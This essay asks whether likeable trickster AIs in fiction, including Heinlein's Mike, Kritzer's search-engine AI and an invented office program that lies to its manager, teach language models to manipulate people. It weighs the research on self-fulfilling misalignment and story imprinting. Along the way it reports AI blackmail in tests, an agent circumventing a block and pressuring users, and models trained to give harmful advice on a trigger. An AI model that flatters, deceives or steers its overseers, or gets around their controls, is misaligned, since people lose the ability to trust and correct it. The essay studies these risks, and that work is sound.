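# Whether charming portrayals of mischievous AI in training text normalize manipulation

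## What the question asks and how models learn from stories

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text from an enormous collection of books, websites and other documents, including a good deal of fiction about artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the worry about this fiction concerns its villains. Trickster stories have received much less attention. In these sympathetic or comic stories, an AI gets its way by outwitting the people in charge of it, usually with the reader on its side. The question is whether models that learn from many such stories come to treat manipulation as endearing and acceptable, and whether they then manipulate the people who use them.

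### Two published tricksters

Robert Heinlein's 1966 novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1997 edition) contains one of the best-known examples. Mike is the computer that runs the telephones, air supply and payroll of a penal colony on the Moon. He has become conscious and developed a sense of humour, and the narrator, a repairman called Mannie, mentions early on that he "wasn't completely honest". As a joke, Mike issues a janitor a pay cheque that is ten million billion dollars too large. Mannie calls Mike a "great big overgrown lovable kid who ought to be kicked". He congratulates Mike, tells him that the joke will not be funny twice, and offers him a deal. Mike will describe each new prank in advance, Mannie will stop the dangerous ones (such as leaving the oxygen out of the air), and both will keep the arrangement secret while Mannie charges the colony's rulers for "correcting" the rest.

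Within one chapter, written in an affectionate tone, a machine and its repairman have agreed to deceive the machine's owners. Mike later joins a revolt, impersonates the colony's Warden in messages to Earth, plays a revolutionary chairman who does not exist, and has a hand in an election that his friends win. The colony gains its independence, and Mannie mourns Mike as his best friend. In a 1966 review, the critic Algis Budrys suggested a darker reading in which Mike also manipulates the human heroes to improve his own position.

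Naomi Kritzer's "Cat Pictures Please", which won the 2016 Hugo Award for best short story, is gentler. An AI emerges by accident from a search engine and wants to look at pictures of cats and to help people without their knowing. It can see where its users live, what they buy and what they hide from one another. It tries to steer three of them towards better lives, partly by moving some search results above others.

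Readers liked the story. Steffen, in *Hugo Short Story Review*, found the AI "very likeable and easy to root for", but also said that its changes were undetectable and that the power of real search companies was a frightening subject. Weeks, in *Clarkesworld #100, January 2015*, called the story "a charming tale" and the best evidence yet that nobody need fear the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses our own. King, in *Kindness Constructed in Technology*, went further and described an AI that improves people's lives "without terrorizing, manipulating, or harming them". Yet King also quotes the AI complaining that it could sort out a compulsive shopper's troubles if only she would let it run her life for a week. Three readers are too few to represent readers in general, and their reactions don't show how a language model processes the same text. They do show how easily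 secret steering can pass for kindness when the one doing it is likeable.

### One plot, told three ways

Published stories differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of charm, and an invented example is easier to control. An office program called Pim keeps the calendar at a small insurance firm. The manager, Mr Harcourt, decides to cancel the staff's August holiday so that they can rehearse a presentation about his achievements. Pim tells him that his memo on leadership is the best it has read, and that head office is looking for managers who let their teams rest. Both statements are false. Harcourt restores the holiday, believes the idea was his own, and never learns the truth.

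Here is the admiring version:

> Pim had read four thousand memos, and Mr Harcourt's was comfortably the worst. "Sir," Pim wrote, "I have never seen leadership put so well." Harcourt glowed. Pim let him glow for a minute, then mentioned, as if remarking on the weather, that head office had its eye on managers bold enough to let their people rest. By noon the holiday was back, and Harcourt was telling everyone how he had thought of it. Thanks to good old Pim, the staff packed their swimming things.

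The menacing version keeps every event:

> Pim had read everything Mr Harcourt had ever written, and it knew he was weak to flattery. "Sir," it wrote, "I have never seen leadership put so well." It let the praise sink in, then told him the lie about head office. By noon the holiday was back, and Harcourt was telling everyone how he had come to think of it. The staff packed their swimming things, and nobody wondered what else the program could make him sign.

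And the flat one:

> Pim told Mr Harcourt that his memo was the best account of leadership it had read, then that head office was looking for managers who let their teams rest. Both statements were false. At noon Mr Harcourt reinstated the August holiday and described the decision as his own. The staff went on holiday, and Mr Harcourt did not learn that the statements were false.

Pim tells the same two lies each time and exploits the same vanity. Only the narrator's attitude changes. The case is deliberately mild: Harcourt loses little, the staff gain a week at the seaside, and many people would forgive the program at once. This makes it a fair test of whether charm and a good cause can soften a judgement.

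### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation here means getting someone to believe or do something by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement. Philosophers have no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most theories into three families, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each family misses cases. If manipulation is hidden influence, nagging and guilt trips don't count, because their targets notice them. If it is trickery, Iago's campaign against Othello counts, but a charm offensive is harder to explain because it may not create any false belief.

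The definition used here joins several of these ideas with an "or". It resembles one that the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, in which a manipulator uses deception or plays on a supposed weakness of the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a definition like this leaves open what the different forms of manipulation have in common. That is a defect in a theory, but it is tolerable in a working definition, which only needs to identify cases of manipulation. Pim meets the definition in two ways, by lying to Harcourt and by exploiting his vanity.

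Kritzer's AI is harder to classify, because reordering search results looks like what economists call a nudge, a subtle, non-coercive influence on people's decisions that is meant to help them choose better. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging. Defenders of nudges point out that something has to go at eye level, and search results likewise have to come in some order. The encyclopedia responds with the example of a passenger in a crowded subway car, who is bound to bump into people but is not entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Some influence is unavoidable, but that does not excuse every deliberate use of it. People still disagree about whether nudges in general are manipulative. But Kritzer's AI chooses the order for its effect on particular people and conceals that it has done so, which is manipulation on the definition used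 here, even though its intentions are kind.

Honest persuasion can appeal to emotion without being manipulative. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, permits an AI assistant to use evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Pim could fairly have appealed to Harcourt's self-interest by telling him that several of the staff had already paid for flights and would resent him for years, if that were true.

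A harmless prank may also involve a false belief, but usually a short-lived one, and the joke tends to depend on the victim finding out. Mike's giant pay cheque fits this description, since the janitor knew he could not cash it and sold it to a collector. The plan to bill the colony's rulers for repairs does not fit, because it works only as long as they don't find out.

Open refusal involves no trick. Anthropic asks Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines a task. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it may not deliberately do poor work while implying that this is its best. Pim could have openly declined to send the cancellation notice. Open refusal can also be comic, as in Arthur C. Clarke's "The Pacifist" (1956), where a military computer answers theoretical questions but responds to every military problem by insulting the general in charge. The reader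 enjoys seeing the general look foolish, but the only deceiver is the human designer who secretly programmed the insults. Many stories about defiant machines therefore fall outside the question.

The constitution is stricter about white lies than ordinary manners are. Claude should not tell someone that it loves a gift it dislikes, so presumably it should not praise a bad memo either. One reason given is that an assistant talks with many people, so a lie that seems justified in one office can damage trust in all the others.

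### What "normalize" could mean for a model

A story normalizes something when its audience comes to find that thing ordinary or excusable. For a language model, "normalize" could refer to three quite different changes.

Training on trickster stories might simply make a model good at writing scenes like Pim's. Nobody disputes this effect, and novelists who use these systems would want it. Writing such a scene doesn't make an assistant dishonest. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own views, and counts role-play and commissioned persuasive essays as performative.

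A model might also judge manipulation more leniently. Suppose a company has a model review the logs of its other AI programs and flag misconduct. If the model reports Pim when the portrayal is menacing but not when it is admiring, charm has changed its judgement of identical behaviour. Or a model might manipulate people itself. If it had Pim's job, with a real calendar and a vain manager, it might flatter and mislead him to protect the staff.

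The dispute is about lenient judgement and manipulative conduct. A model, like a person, can show one without the other. It might condemn flattery in an essay but flatter people when working in an office, or it might excuse Pim warmly but never lie. A test of a model's opinions is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour. Experiments on behaviour often report a misalignment rate, which is the share of test cases in which a model picks or performs the action that the test's designers count as wrong.

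### How a story could reach an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in text from a huge corpus, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true continuation more likely. Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality text. In post-training, developers use example conversations and rewards to turn the text predictor into the Assistant, the helpful character that the finished model plays when it talks with users.

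The word "character" is fairly literal here. To predict Pim's next line, a model needs some internal representation of how a flattering, scheming office program writes, and it needs another for Harcourt. A persona is a character, with its traits and habits, that a model can represent and act out. Pretraining leaves a model with a vast number of personas, and post-training makes one of them, the Assistant, the default.

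This process rewards the model for predicting all characters accurately, good or bad, without rewarding it for approving of Pim. Trickster stories can change an assistant's conduct only if what the model has learned about Pim affects how it plays the Assistant. There are two main ideas about how that might happen.

One is role-play triggered by the situation. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* explains that a prompt resembling stories about scheming machines may lead a model to act as the schemer would, because such text usually continues that way. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, calls the models "word- and story-prediction machines" and cites Anthropic's account of how this has gone wrong. When Claude faced an ethically difficult situation that its post-training had not covered, it treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and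 fell back on what pretraining had led it to expect of an AI in that position. A task with a pompous manager and put-upon staff closely resembles the opening of a trickster story, so it could trigger the same kind of role-play.

The other idea is out-of-context learning, in which a model applies something it learned in training to a new situation without any mention of it in the prompt. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on a dataset containing lines such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When a prompt then told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. The prompt did not mention German or Pangolin, so the model had to combine the two facts from its training and apply the result to itself. Similarly, a model trained on a thousand stories about assistants like Pim might learn that office assistants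 handle difficult bosses with flattery, and act on that when told that it is an office assistant.

The analogy is loose because the rule was explicit in the Pangolin data, whereas a model has to infer rules from fiction. Lying to a user also breaks a norm that post-training tries to instil, unlike answering in German. The example shows that a model trained on a description of an AI can come to behave as described, but not that a comic story can have the same effect.

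The broader hypothesis, that text predicting or depicting badly behaved AI makes models behave badly, is called self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who studies it, told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. The narrower term "story imprinting" refers to an assistant adopting traits from characters in the stories it was trained on. The usual examples are frightening. Finn lists *The Terminator*, *2001*, *Ex Machina* and *The Matrix*, and the audience isn't meant to cheer for a machine's small deceptions in any of them. It is unclear whether tricksters would be a worse influence than villains. They might be, because their stories present their misconduct as delightful rather than wrong. But tricksters also tend to be fond of people, and an assistant that picked up that fondness along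 with the guile would be less dangerous than one that picked up a killer robot's malice.

Researchers can test such questions with synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that look like ordinary pretraining text. They could generate thousands of stories like Pim's in each of the three tones, train a separate copy of the same model on each set, and compare how the copies behave.

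### Four links in the claim

The claim that charming tricksters teach manipulation is a chain of four claims. Experiments bear on each claim, and any of the four could be false.

The argument first requires that text about AI shapes a model's conduct. Without that effect, a model could know every trickster in literature, write new ones on request, and still deal honestly with Mr Harcourt.

For charm to matter, an assistant must copy likeable characters more than others. It may instead copy characters that resemble it. Researchers have found that a persona takes on more traits from characters similar to it, which they call the affinity effect. Pim is an office assistant, and the Assistant often is too. If a model picked up Pim's habits because of that similarity, it would pick them up just as readily from a humourless Pim.

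The story's tone has to matter, meaning that a narrator's approval or amusement changes what the model learns from the same events. Tone is separate from likeability, because a story can make a character lovable and still disapprove of what he did. Mannie, for example, calls Mike lovable but adds that he ought to be kicked. If tone makes no difference, a model learns as much from the flat account of Pim as from the admiring one, and anybody worried about comic fiction should worry equally about news reports and research papers that describe AI deception. If either tone or likeability turned out not to matter, trickster stories could still influence models, but their charm would add nothing to that influence.

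Finally, the effect has to persist despite dilution and later training. The corpus that contains trickster stories also contains fraud trials, etiquette manuals and many stories in which the liar ends up badly, and post-training then rewards the Assistant for honesty. An effect that is clear in a small model trained on little except Pim stories could vanish in a commercial system, or it could persist unnoticed in unusual situations that post-training didn't cover.

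## The case that likeable tricksters teach manipulation

The charm version of the worry is an extension of the more common one about villains, and nobody seems to have defended it at length in print. A defender would have to borrow from work on rogue machines, from experiments with stories about human helpers, and from criticism of anti-heroes. The argument would run like this:

1. A language model tends to behave as its training text leads it to expect an AI in its position to behave. Alexander Turner argues for this under his online name, TurnTrout, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), and Finn takes a similar view.
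2. The Assistant takes on more from characters who resemble it than from characters who don't. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports this affinity effect in models trained on stories about people.
3. The machine in a trickster story resembles the Assistant more than a villain does. This step belongs to the charm version alone and has no established defender.
4. A trickster story presents deceiving the person in charge as acceptable when the cause is kind, and the model learns that exception along with the plot. Terceiro, in *We accidentally taught AI to play the villain*, comes nearest to this view.
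5. Post-training leaves some of this learning in place. Anthropic holds something similar about villains, having blamed "evil AI" fiction for blackmail in its tests, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*.

If all five are true, a model trained on enough of these stories will sometimes manipulate the people it works for when it would otherwise have been honest.

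### Turner's hypothesis and Finn's diet

The idea that a chatbot plays a character was already circulating when Turner published his essay in March 2025. A reader who replied to Mark Keavney's post *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment* credited the essay "Simulators" with being the first to look at language models as fundamentally narrative. Anthropic now describes its models similarly, as actors or authors.

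Turner argued that developers who train a powerful model on blog posts predicting that such models will have bad goals make the model more likely to adopt those goals. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agreed with Turner's essay but feared that people would use it to blame anyone who discusses the dangers of AI. Turner added a disclaimer that the intervention should be in AI training and that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions.

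Turner is suspicious partly because many kinds of misbehaviour that researchers now find in models closely match what people had already predicted online. Transformer gives three possible reasons, and the match alone isn't enough to tell which is right: the predictions may have been correct, researchers may look only for what they expect, or the writing may have caused the behaviour.

An episode in Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models is harder to dismiss. As a commenter on Turner's essay pointed out, an early version sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken producer from a published experiment on AI deception. According to Transformer, the model sometimes adopted the persona of the deceptive AI in that research, and Anthropic had to take extra measures to stop it. The model had probably learned this from research transcripts, which are not particularly charming. The episode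 supports the claim that text about AI can shape an AI's conduct, but it also suggests that the text need not be charming to do so.

A model's behavior is hard to blame on any one story. Turner's essay describes a model that expressed a preference for staying in operation. A technique for tracing outputs to training text pointed to a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*. Bronson Schoen noted in a comment on the essay that the second most influential passage described an exhausted man staring at a snake. To Schoen, this suggested that models understand self-preservation without help from science fiction. Models might similarly learn manipulation from stories about humans, which also contain plenty of guile.

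Schoen thought that AI fiction might matter more after a model has misbehaved once, when it keeps misbehaving because it is now playing the bad AI. In a comic version, a model in Pim's job might tell Mr Harcourt one lie about head office and then forge a memo from head office, since plots of this kind tend to escalate.

Finn, writing in November 2026, argues that everything a person reads, watches and does becomes raw material for the imagination, and that the AI stories in a model's "imagination diet" are mostly frightening. He compares the developers to parents who tell their toddlers about every bad decision in history and only occasionally about something going right. He points out that real children get stories with positive messages and moral lessons.

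Some of the best-loved children's stories are trickster tales. Puss in Boots, a talking servant cleverer than his master, lies to a king about who owns the land and ends the story in comfort. This supports the argument that charming portrayals normalize manipulation, because training text full of friendly stories may still contain a lot of deceit. But most children who enjoy Puss in Boots do not grow up to be swindlers, which weakens the argument a little.

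Other writers also focus on menacing AI. Terceiro quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who worries about models getting power-hungry personalities from fiction and compares them to people who enjoy the idea of being "evil masterminds". In *Are Misaligned LLMs Acting Out Sci-Fi Stories?*, Keavney concentrates on rogue machines such as HAL and Skynet, and mentions only in passing that sympathetic ones, such as R2-D2 and *Star Trek*'s Data, often go against their programming too.

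Danielle Terceiro, a research fellow at the Centre for Public Christianity, comes closer to addressing charm. Terceiro writes that people have "a soft spot for the bad guys", citing Milton's Satan and the 2019 film *Joker*, and that stories tend to reward decisive action over ethical reflection. Models therefore need to learn that the most compelling character isn't necessarily the one to copy. However, these anti-heroes are tormented and dangerous, and the only fictional AI in the essay is HAL.

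Roger Dearnaley created the Alignment Forum page *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction* to gather stories suitable for training. The page accepts existing fiction that falls short of its standard if contributors list the violations and suggest edits. This requirement makes sense only if a basically good fictional AI can still set a bad example in places.

### Why charm might be worse than villainy

The rest of this argument is inference, because none of this work compares charming machines with menacing ones. *Story Imprinting* suggests that negative behaviour may have more influence when Assistant-like characters display it. A killer robot is clearly unlike an assistant, and post-training, which rewards courtesy and usefulness, should make the Assistant even less like the robot. But Pim is already courteous and useful, so the same training could make the Assistant more like Pim and lead it to adopt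 Pim's guile as well.

Likeable tricksters resemble the Assistant only imperfectly. Sarcastic characters are among the paper's examples of people unlike the Assistant, so an openly mocking trickster may have little influence. Pim's mockery stays in the narration, where Harcourt can't hear it, but many comic machines are rude to people's faces. The argument is therefore stronger for smooth tricksters than for cheeky ones, and some villains, such as the scrupulously polite HAL, may resemble the Assistant more than either.

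A fictional AI's motive may matter more than its manner. HAL kills to protect its mission and Skynet sets out to destroy humanity, and a model trained to put people's interests first has little reason to adopt either aim. But Pim lies so that the staff can have their holiday, and training a model to be kind doesn't remove that motive and might even strengthen it. A kind liar may well do less damage than a cruel one, but developers can recognise cruelty and train against it, whereas well-meant deceit looks like good service to anyone who doesn't know about it.

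Pretraining also teaches a model to predict what happens after a lie. When a villainous machine deceives the crew, the crew usually becomes alarmed, discovers the lie and tries to shut the machine down. In a trickster story, the lie works, harms nobody the reader likes and goes unpunished. A model that had learned this pattern would assign a higher probability to a soothing lie when its prompt described a helpful AI and a difficult boss, even if the model didn't approve of lying.

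Such prompts are common because many assistants handle calendars, emails and expense claims for people who are sometimes vain or wrong. If a prompt's similarity to a story can trigger role-play, far more prompts could trigger it by resembling office comedy than by resembling space opera, since few assistants will ever run a spaceship.

These small lies are also more serious than they look because the victim is the one in charge. Developers depend on the people overseeing a model to notice when it goes wrong and correct it, which they can't do if the model tells them flattering lies. In a trickster story, the overseer's authority is an obstacle, and the reader is meant to enjoy seeing the trickster get around it. An assistant that followed this pattern might, without any malice, in effect choose which of its supervisors got the truth, which would be far more dangerous than a cancelled rehearsal.

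### What human audiences excuse

Psychologists have found that people judge wrongdoers less harshly when they like them. In *Humanizing the Transgressor and Lightening the Immoral Behavior*, Moreno-Gata, Rodríguez-Torres and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 229 British adults to read that a person called LM was either warm, honest and competent or the reverse. Participants then learned that LM had started a false rumour or slept with a friend's partner, read LM's excuse, and rated the severity of the act from 1 to 7. The average was 5.05 for the likeable LM and 5.47 for the unlikeable one. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.023) but small, given that first impressions of the two LMs averaged 6.58 and 1.46 out of 7. Liking may not explain the whole difference, because the flattering description also called LM honest, which may have made the excuse more believable.

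The evidence on fiction is weaker. In *The Role of Moral Disengagement*, Krakowiak and Tsay had 312 students read about a climber who embezzles money and leaves a friend behind on Mount Everest. Students who excused him more also liked him more, though on average they excused him little (2.34 out of 7). *The Impact of Perceived Character Similarity and Identification on Moral Disengagement*, another analysis of the same students, found that those who felt similar to the climber excused him more, a rough human counterpart to the affinity effect. These are correlations, and excusing the climber may have led students to like him. Humour may also have an effect. *When Dark Humor and Moral Judgment Meet in Sacrificial Dilemmas* cites an earlier finding that mirth made people more permissive about breaking moral rules, while the uplift from watching a virtuous act made them less permissive.

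The analogy with models may fail. The usual explanation for such leniency is that people want to keep liking the characters and enjoying the story, and pretraining gives a model no enjoyment to protect. These studies also measured judgement and did not check whether participants went on to spread rumours or embezzle money themselves.

Human leniency could still reach a model indirectly, because people write reviews, fan fiction and forum posts about the machines they love, and models train on those too. King's review, for example, praised Kritzer's AI for helping people without manipulating them. A model could learn from such text that secret steering by a likeable machine doesn't count as manipulation. But that would change how the model judges such behaviour, and might never change how it acts.

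### Stories that condemn trickery

One objection is that a model also reads a great deal of text that condemns trickery. In a related point about AI villains, AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that models learn from thousands of stories about good AIs as well as bad ones, and from millions about good or bad people. It isn't clear why a few comic AI characters should outweigh all that.

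Turner answered a similar question from a reader who doubted that developers could keep a model ignorant of deception for long. He replied that a model may well find out that deception exists, but his concern was that training it on text that says "AI deceives" might make it actually deceive. By the same reasoning, a model could learn from *Othello* that people detest a liar and still expect helpful office software to lie, because the play is only about people.

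A defender of the charm version can't rely on this reply alone, because *Story Imprinting* found that human characters influence the Assistant too. If the Assistant can pick up habits from people in stories, it presumably picks them up from honest and disgraced characters as well as charming ones. The defender then has to argue that characters have more influence when they resemble the Assistant. P. G. Wodehouse's Jeeves, the impeccably polite valet who manages his employer by stealth, resembles it much more than Iago does. This saves the argument but extends the worry to a good deal of comic fiction about servants.

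It is also unclear how much fiction condemns its immoral characters. *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others* reports that most of the most-watched shows on Netflix have immoral protagonists, and that people spent more hours on shows whose protagonists were more immoral. However, viewing figures are a poor guide to what a training corpus contains, and a show about a criminal can still condemn him, for example by sending him to prison in the last episode.

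A better answer is that stories condemning liars don't contradict stories with charming ones. Together they teach a rule with an exception: lying for gain is wicked, but lying to a pompous fool for everyone's good is delightful. A model predicts text better if it learns both the rule and the exception, so more stories about wicked liars need not weaken what it has learned about Pim. But the model may learn only that such lies are delightful in comic fiction, which is a narrower exception than the argument needs. To find out, researchers would have to test the model on ordinary office work, with nothing in the prompt that resembles a story.

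## The case that these stories do little or nothing

After the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes catastrophically wrong, some readers objected that future models would train on it and might act it out. The group's 2025 reply is probably the fullest statement of the sceptical case. It concerns villains, as most of the opposing work does, but nearly all of it applies to tricksters as well.

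### What sceptics deny

A few sceptics deny that these stories have any effect. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article called the idea that AI learns bad behaviour from literature "fundamentally mistaken". On this view, fictional machines resist being switched off because resistance is a sensible step towards almost any goal, and a clever enough real machine would work this out without reading fiction. A model could also discover Pim's methods unaided, since flattery works on vain managers outside fiction too.

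Other sceptics accept that the stories have an effect but think it is too small to matter or that later training easily removes it. The AI Futures Project makes both claims, though it accepts that self-fulfilling misalignment can happen "when the conditions are exactly right".

It takes different evidence to test whether these stories have no effect, a negligible effect, or an effect that post-training easily removes. One well-controlled experiment that finds an effect is enough to refute the claim that there is none, but it doesn't settle whether the effect matters in practice unless the researchers used a realistic amount of the text. Even a large effect can disappear in post-training, so only tests of finished models can show whether removal works, preferably in situations the developers did not train for. A developer who thinks the effect is negligible can ignore it, but one who thinks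 it is easily removed still has to remove it and check the result.

### Rewards as the likelier culprit

The essay's theoretical argument is that pretraining influences a model's values less than post-training does. In one part of post-training, developers reward answers that fit the values they want. The essay notes that Claude mostly behaves like the honest and helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and hardly at all like the Terminator. Claude even seems to share Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most people who write on the internet care less about and most fictional robots ignore. When Claude does misbehave, for instance through sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the essay usually attributes this to what post-training rewarded.

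This explanation fits Pim rather well. If a real office assistant told Mr Harcourt that his memo was the best it had ever read, raters who preferred pleasant answers would be a more likely cause than a comic story.

In the other part of post-training, a model practises on mathematics, coding and computer tasks, and earns rewards for success. The essay predicts that this will produce a drive to succeed that treats rules as obstacles. In its example, an AI agent run by the software company Replit edited a critical file despite instructions not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get around the block, then tried to talk users into editing the file for it. Such an agent comes to manipulate people by pursuing its task, without needing a trickster to copy. The group expected this kind of training to grow from 1–10% of computing effort to about half by 2026, though it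 said it knew of no formal argument that a larger share of computing shapes a larger share of a model's values.

Some experiments support the claim that post-training removes what documents teach. The essay cites an Anthropic experiment in which post-training undid most of the effect of documents about cheating AIs, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that the effects of documents about good and bad AIs mostly faded. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), however, found that such effects weakened but persisted.

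The most important reply to the AI Futures essay is a reader's comment that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining when a situation is too unlike anything in post-training. The reader gave the example of chatbots that encourage people's delusions, much as Iago might. Someone defending the essay asked why, in that case, chatbots had not copied literature's many rude and insulting characters, and attributed sycophancy to raters who like approval. The reader then proposed that post-training makes the model a flatterer, and that pretraining has taught it what flatterers tend to do next.

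That compromise gives more reason to worry about tricksters than about Iago, because a model that post-training has made both pleasing and kind is far more like Pim than like the false friends who do most of the flattering in literature.

Anthropic's own investigation supports the idea of falling back, at least for blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly attributed Claude 4 models' blackmail of engineers in tests to gaps in safety training, rather than to rewards that accidentally encouraged it or a habit that spread from other training. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, while the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools. Alignment also improved during reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of post-training, which counts against rewards as the source. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more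 when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it had stepped out of the character that Anthropic trained.

None of this shows which stories the model fell back on. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a sceptical forum post from May 2026, takes its title from the idea that writing about a thing helps to bring it about. It suggests that the test contained so many clues pointing to blackmail that the model may have cast itself as a disgruntled employee, drawing on the many stories in which people blackmail other people. It also suggests that reinforcement learning may have given the model a weak drive for power. Kutasov and colleagues' results make that less likely, but they don't rule out the explanation from human stories.

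### Can anyone trace behaviour to a story?

In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) argue that models inherit storytelling patterns from human writing, but they also raise serious doubts about this thesis. Developers repeatedly retrain a model on people's judgements of its answers, in one case every week with fresh data. The model people use is therefore no longer the one that learned from the corpus, which makes it hard to justify blaming stories in particular for its behaviour. Rigby and colleagues add that technical and instructional text may shape models more than narrative does, since models are good at mathematics and code, which owe little to narrative.

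Retraining gives us good reason to doubt claims that a finished chatbot flatters a manager because it learned from P. G. Wodehouse. But the stories may still have an effect, even if nobody can trace it. Researchers can also get around this problem by giving identical post-training to copies of a model that learned from different stories. The point about technical text is weaker, because a model could learn algebra from textbooks and still learn from comedies how to treat a difficult boss.

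Sceptics might take more comfort from a role-playing benchmark that Rigby and colleagues describe. Yi and colleagues found that models play virtuous characters well and get worse as the characters become more villainous, often replacing deceit with obvious moralising. Yi and colleagues mainly attribute this to safety training. Rigby and colleagues suspect that it also happens because human writing contains more stories of decent behaviour than of bad behaviour. Under either explanation, a model that struggles to play a manipulative villain on request seems unlikely to manipulate people in ordinary use. The finding is less reassuring about Pim, whose kind motives make it more like the characters that models play well.

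### One story among millions

The AI Futures Project also offers practical arguments that it thinks would hold even if its theory is wrong. The best known is that any one story is "a drop in the ocean", because almost all the text ever written shapes a model. It also argues that a new scenario does more good by making people think about the future of AI than harm as training data.

The argument that any one story is a tiny part of a training corpus is a sound defence of an individual writer, such as Naomi Kritzer, who wrote "Cat Pictures Please". It is a weaker defence of the genre, because a developer who assembles a corpus decides about all the stories at once. Rare stories can also have a surprisingly large effect. *Story Imprinting* trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helper who had been insulted began to give subtly harmful advice in a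 friendly tone. Afterwards the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a user who turned rude, and in none with users who stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

The experiment made the effect more likely than a real corpus would, though. Nobody insulted the helper in the other 5,900 stories, so the stories included no example of a helper taking an insult well. Real corpora contain plenty of people who put up with rude bosses and remain honest.

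One expert consulted for the essay said that text about a specific, named AI model might matter more than text about AI in general, because a later model may identify with it. That would fit the behavior of the early Claude 4 model that took on the persona of the deceptive AI in Anthropic's research. It would also make most trickster stories less worrying, since characters such as Pim and Mike don't share a name with any model that developers sell.

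The essay adds that if the effect did turn out to be serious, AI companies could leave the offending text out of training or instruct models not to worry about it, which is far easier than getting everyone to stop writing about AI. A real effect might even be good news, because a million stories about cooperative AIs would then be enough to produce a cooperative AI. One of the essay's authors later admitted thinking this was a joke. But *examples of self fulfilling prophecies in ai alignment*, a forum discussion, quotes the same author announcing a $5,000 grant to Aaron Silverbook to generate about five thousand novels in which AI goes well.

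This remedy could backfire with tricksters. A novel in which a lovable machine secretly steers humanity into utopia appears to be about AI going well, and Kritzer's AI would probably qualify too. Whoever chooses the stories would have to check the machine's methods as well as whether everyone ends up happy.

The essay's last practical argument is that anyone who switches on a superintelligence while hoping that odd details of its pretraining won't matter has already failed. The essay compares this to riding in a self-driving car whose destination depends on the sum of all human text, and begging people never to write about Death Valley. The argument is persuasive as advice about superintelligence, but less useful to a firm that already uses an ordinary AI assistant to manage its calendar.

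### Models can tell fiction from fact

A more basic objection is that models can recognize fiction. A reader can enjoy Pim's lies without concluding that office software ought to lie, and perhaps a model can be trained on them without drawing that conclusion either. Nobody seems to have developed this into a full argument about training, but research on how models handle fiction gives it some support.

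Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave small language models sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They found that the models keep the two colours apart with an internal tag that marks which context a value belongs to. The researchers could change which colour a model reported by altering the tag. The models used much the same tag for films, beliefs, memories and hypotheticals. Models also seem to have little trouble telling real things from fictional ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model put the probability of being real at 0.994 on average for real things such as minerals and rivers, and at 0.002 for well-known fictional ones.

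So a model can probably tell that Pim is made up, but it may still learn something from Pim about how assistants behave. Steele and colleagues studied facts about coloured objects within a single prompt, and training may work differently. In a companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) report that the stored value carries no mark of whether it belongs to a character's belief or to reality. The model separates the two only when it looks the value up. If something similar happens in training, which is speculation, a habit learned from a story might not be permanently marked as fiction. Training can also blur the boundary between real and invented things. After researchers trained models on synthetic documents, the average gap between the probabilities the models gave to real things and to newly invented ones fell from 0.938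 to 0.620, though the gap for well-known fiction shrank much less.

*Story Imprinting* answers this more directly. In its training examples, a user asks for a story and the Assistant supplies one, so the context clearly marked the text as fiction. The model still picked up the insulted helper's habit and used it in ordinary conversations about cooking, coding and home safety. A clear fictional context evidently isn't enough to prevent this, at least when no further post-training follows the stories.

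### What a comedy about a bully teaches

Models might also learn from trickster stories without learning deceit. No one seems to have made this argument in print, but it is reasonable. A reader of Pim's story might conclude that staff deserve their time off, that friends should stick up for one another, or that managers should be less pompous. Bullies in comedies lose in many different ways, whether through a trick, an open refusal, luck or their own stupidity. Sympathy for the underdog is common to these stories, and a model trained on many of them might learn that sympathy more reliably than any particular method of defeating a bully.

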